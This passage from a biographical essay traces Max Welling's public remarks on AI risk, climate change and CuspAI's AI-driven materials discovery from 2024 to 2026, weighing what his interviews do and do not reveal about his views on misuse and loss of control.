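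Science and Cocktails attributes one prediction to him, that the same techniques would soon change scientific research much more than they had changed games, images or chatbots. Its announcement gives the examples of materials for capturing carbon, better batteries and designs for fusion reactors. Four years earlier, the same organiser had advertised a talk by him by asking whether AI threatens our existence. This announcement doesn't include that question, but the talk was on a different subject, and the organiser promised that he would answer all the audience's questions about AI, so somebody may well have asked it. The announcement also names him as the author of a work called "About Living with Artificial Intelligence", which is an obvious place to look for a fuller account of his views.

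An hour-long interview titled "AI, Science, and Humanity" may also date from around this time, although the language model company Cohere released it as a podcast on 19 July 2024, according to Cohere Labs' *Exploring the unknown, together*. The biography on Cohere Labs' episode page is almost identical to the one in the Copenhagen announcement. It still places Welling at Microsoft Research and doesn't mention CuspAI, although CuspAI had launched in June and he had discussed it on another podcast on 9 July.

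The simplest explanation is that Cohere recorded the conversation months before releasing it, perhaps in late 2023. Cohere could also have copied an old biography. The word "Humanity" in the title doesn't necessarily refer to risks to humanity, since Cohere says the series is about researchers' careers and calls research "inherently a human endeavour". The episode page has no transcript, so it doesn't show whether the conversation covered extinction.

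## What he has said since co-founding CuspAI, 2024 to 2026

Since CuspAI launched in June 2024, Welling has mostly talked in public about new materials and climate change. His fullest statement on the dangers of AI in these years is a short written interview from September 2025, in which he worried about misuse and threats to democracy. In 2026 he made a few remarks about superintelligence and automation. It is unknown whether he has taken a side in that year's debate about slowing AI down.

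### CuspAI and its advisers

At the launch, Welling asked people to imagine a search engine for every material that could be made (Hogg, 2024, *The 'Godfather of AI' quit Google a year ago*). Users would specify the properties they need, and the software would propose candidates. CuspAI began with materials that capture carbon dioxide and has since taken on other problems, including removing long-lasting pollutants from water. Industrial partners make and test the materials, and CuspAI keeps part of the rights so that it can earn royalties (Kahn, 2025, *Startup aiming to build AI models for chemistry adds two AI 'godfathers'*). In June 2024 Welling was working four days a week for the company and one for the university, Innovation Origins reported.

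Welling's stated reason for co-founding CuspAI was climate change, which he described to Amsterdam Science Park in October 2024 as now the most urgent of society's problems. He was explaining his choice of work. Taken literally, his statement ranks climate change as more urgent than any danger from AI, but not necessarily as a larger problem.

Hinton became an adviser to CuspAI at its launch, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had joined him by March 2025. The two disagree sharply about extinction. According to Miailhe in *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen*, Hinton has put the chance that AI will end humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. NPO Radio 1's *De ‘Godfather van AI’ slaat alarm* (2026) covers his warning in November 2026 of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. LeCun rejects the fear of extinction, as he did on the panel that Welling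 moderated in 2015.

Hinton's role doesn't show that Welling shares his fears, any more than LeCun's role shows that he doesn't. Companies choose scientific advisers for their knowledge and reputation, and Chad Edwards, CuspAI's chief executive, told Kahn that well-known researchers have a "snowball effect" on recruitment. Welling had also worked with Hinton more than twenty years earlier, which is another possible explanation for Hinton's role.

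Hinton's statement for the launch is also little help in establishing Welling's own views. Hinton said of the challenges that humanity will face in the coming decade, "Some will be caused by AI while others can be ..." Almost everyone in the dispute could accept that. Edwards's own example of a challenge caused by AI was the energy use and carbon emissions of data centres, not extinction.

### The interview of September 2025

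The conference organiser World Summit AI published *Max Welling: Will AI Save Us—or Break Us?* (2025) on its blog three weeks before its Amsterdam event, where Welling was a speaker. The page includes ticket links. CuspAI raised $100 million the same month, according to the editor's note to *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, a Latent Space podcast episode from February 2026. Both the organiser and Welling therefore had something to promote, and nobody pressed him on vague answers.

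The first three questions were about positive topics. Welling's dream scenario was to make carbon capture cheaper, since by some estimates it cost $800 per ton. Of his recent work, he was proud of an open dataset made with Meta and some new materials that were then being tested. He chose materials discovery as a use of AI that deserved more attention, and admitted that he was biased.

World Summit AI then asked Welling for one nightmare scenario, "whether realistic or speculative", and for its warning signs. He answered that tools for designing medicines or materials could be misused, but he gave no warning signs. More generally, he said, people need to be careful that nobody uses AI to manipulate society or threaten democracy. He wanted guardrails in the tools, and he wanted industry, researchers and regulators to work to keep powerful technology out of the wrong hands. He recommended countering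 manipulation with greater public awareness and more transparent AI systems, whose decisions people can understand.

This answer is more informative than his earlier silences about loss of control, because the question explicitly allowed speculation. He could have described an AI that escapes human control but chose misuse, which suggests that misuse worried him most, or at least that it was the danger he most wanted to publicise. It doesn't show that he thought loss of control impossible, since the question asked for only one scenario. He also didn't say how much harm he had in mind, so it is unclear whether he was describing a catastrophic risk.

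Asked who could prevent the nightmare, he wrote "Everyone!" He said that governments, large technology companies and startups should all talk and work together, and that CuspAI had a responsibility to join the public debate and inform decision-makers about dual use. This answer is vague about who has to act when a particular tool turns out to be dangerous. In 2023 he had been more specific, proposing risk-based rules and a rapid response team.

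Asked next about neglected topics, Welling named AI for science, then said that data centres can't keep growing at the current rate because they would use too much energy and might increase air pollution. He wanted more efficient AI, closer to a biological brain. His objection was to the environmental effects of that growth, and he wasn't calling for AI to slow down for safety. It would largely disappear if researchers could run the same models on a tenth of the energy, though that wouldn't address worries about loss of control.

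He thought that within decades new materials might make energy practically free and end shortages of food and water, and that there might be drugs, vaccines and antibiotics for almost all known diseases. He hedged these hopes with "not unthinkable" and "perhaps". Expecting such benefits from AI does not rule out fearing that it could cause a catastrophe.

The last question was whether AGI is near and when it will arrive. Welling gave neither a date nor a definition. He said there was a lot of uncertainty around AI, but that "we still have the chance to choose what kind of future we're building", and he encouraged young people to work on meaningful problems. He may have had no estimate, or he may have thought the question unhelpful. He didn't repeat the claim from his 2019 interview with Byron Reese that human-level AI was "very far away". He may have lost confidence in that estimate, but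 an evasive answer is poor evidence that he has a new one. He spoke as if people are in control for now. The word "still" may mean that he thinks the chance could pass, or it may just be encouragement.

All the dangers he named in the interview come from what people do with AI. Designing a poison and manipulating voters are misuse, and pollution from data centres is a side effect of ordinary use. None of them involves an AI system that pursues its own aims or resists correction, as the argument for loss of control does. Some of his remedies would help little against such a system, because keeping it away from people who would misuse it would not change its aims. Transparency could help against both misuse and loss of control, since people who understand why a system acts as it does are more likely to notice that its aims are wrong, but he recommended it as a remedy for manipulation.

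Welling may also have left out extinction because the setting was promotional. A founder who is raising money and advertising a talk has little to gain from bringing it up. But Welling volunteered a danger that applies to his own product, which makes it more likely that he meant it. His answer was also fairly safe, since hardly anyone in the field denies that dual use is a problem.

### Why dual use matters for a materials company

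Software of this kind searches for substances with whatever properties its users request. A manufacturer might ask for a coating that is harmless to people, and somebody else might ask the same program for a substance that harms them. The search is much the same in both cases. A real example is the medicine-designing model that could also design biochemical weapons.

A design still has to be turned into a material, and Welling stressed to Latent Space how complicated it is to do that and bring the material into the real world. This difficulty also hinders people with bad intentions. He also said that CuspAI invests in a new direction only once it has found a good industrial partner, because the partners know their field. That arrangement also limits who benefits from the tools. The limit would matter more if the company achieved his long-term vision, in which a user types in a request and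 a distant laboratory starts experimenting. The guardrails he asked for in 2025 would then have to stop dangerous requests before anyone carried them out.

Open release raises a related problem, because developers can't recall a model once others have downloaded it. In July 2024 Welling discussed the importance of open models and the ethics of releasing powerful ones on The Neil Ashton Podcast, according to the episode description on ivy.fm. The chapter on ethics lasts just under four minutes, and the description doesn't include his conclusion. A carbon-capture dataset like the one he published with Meta is an easy case, but a model that can design toxic substances is much harder, and it is unclear where between the two he would draw the line.

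### Superintelligence and automated laboratories

In the Latent Space episode, Welling explained why CuspAI doesn't use the word "superintelligence" to describe its plans. "I don't quite know what it means", he said, and he didn't want to oversell the company's work. In 2019 he and Frank van Harmelen had defined the term in a single sentence, so he may have become more sceptical of it, or he may just have disliked the way companies were using it. He was talking about how to describe a product, so the remark doesn't show whether he thinks an AI that surpasses people in everything is possible or dangerous.

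Welling said CuspAI was connecting its software to experiments and adding agents, AI programs that carry out several steps on their own, to search the literature and organise the work. But he rejected the idea of a "dark lab" that people could lock and leave to find something interesting, at least for a long time to come. He envisioned a chemist still deciding which proposed materials are good, and doubted anybody could completely automate the work of materials experts within five years.

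This is the closest he came in these years to a forecast about AI's abilities. If he thinks chemists will still be needed in 2031, he presumably doesn't expect superintelligence before then. The inference is weak, because part of the difficulty he described is physical. A new class of materials needs different laboratory equipment, and even a very intelligent system would have to wait for someone to build or adapt that equipment.

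Welling wanted to keep a chemist in charge for practical reasons, such as chemists knowing things that the software doesn't, rather than as a safeguard against loss of control. He also expected their role to shrink as CuspAI automated one task after another. At one point he said that "in the end, the whole thing is automated", which is hard to reconcile with a chemist having the final say. People who worry about a gradual loss of control have this kind of step-by-step handover in mind, though mainly in government and the wider economy, where the consequences would be far greater than in a search for better batteries. Welling didn't discuss the possibility of a gradual loss of control.

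The danger he spoke of in the episode was climate change. He said he was still worried about it and that people don't quite understand how bad four degrees of warming could be.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the debate of 2026

There is no confirmation that Welling signed the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition, and no known response from him. He has said he doesn't quite know what "superintelligence" means, which might make someone hesitate to ban it, but he said this months later and in another context.

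In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers were gambling with people's lives, according to EenVandaag's *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Walraven (2026) writes in *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence* that talks between Amodei, other technology leaders and President Trump ended that month in an agreement of little more than 300 words.

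Welling is not known to have commented publicly on these events. Dutch broadcasters consulted other experts, such as Bert Hubert in NPO Radio 1's *Techexpert Bert Hubert over waarschuwing AI-topmannen* and Jarno Duursma on EenVandaag, and there is no sign that they asked Welling. He could have commented soon afterwards at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam, held from 22 to 24 September, but his speaker page gives no subject for his talk, and reports of what he said there are hard to find.

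His other known appearances were mostly on different subjects:

- In May 2025 he was due to speak to Dutch technology managers about how Europe could catch up in AI. CIO Platform Nederland's *What's next for AI in Europe?* (2025) also promised advice on what can go wrong when a company adopts AI, which probably meant business problems. It mentions a lecture on economics for the weekly EW that year as well, whose text is hard to find.
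- In July 2026 he and Edwards discussed faster materials discovery with an investor, in an interview introduced by Cheng (2026), in *CuspAI*.
- In August 2026 he argued that the next advance in AI may come from physics, in TWIML AI's *Why the Next AI Breakthrough May Come from Physics with Max Welling* (2026). The episode summary doesn't mention risk. Someone who thinks that larger models aren't enough may expect AGI later, but a new idea could also bring it sooner, so this doesn't reveal his timeline.

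The most promising recent source is a long video interview in Dutch, which Baijens announced on 16 November in *Max Welling over AI, CuspAI en de parallellen tussen AI en quantumfysica* (2026). Baijens lists the disruption AI is causing, its opportunities and its dangers among the subjects, but doesn't specify which dangers. The only remark he quotes, that "we are in the middle of a revolution", could express either alarm or enthusiasm about AI.
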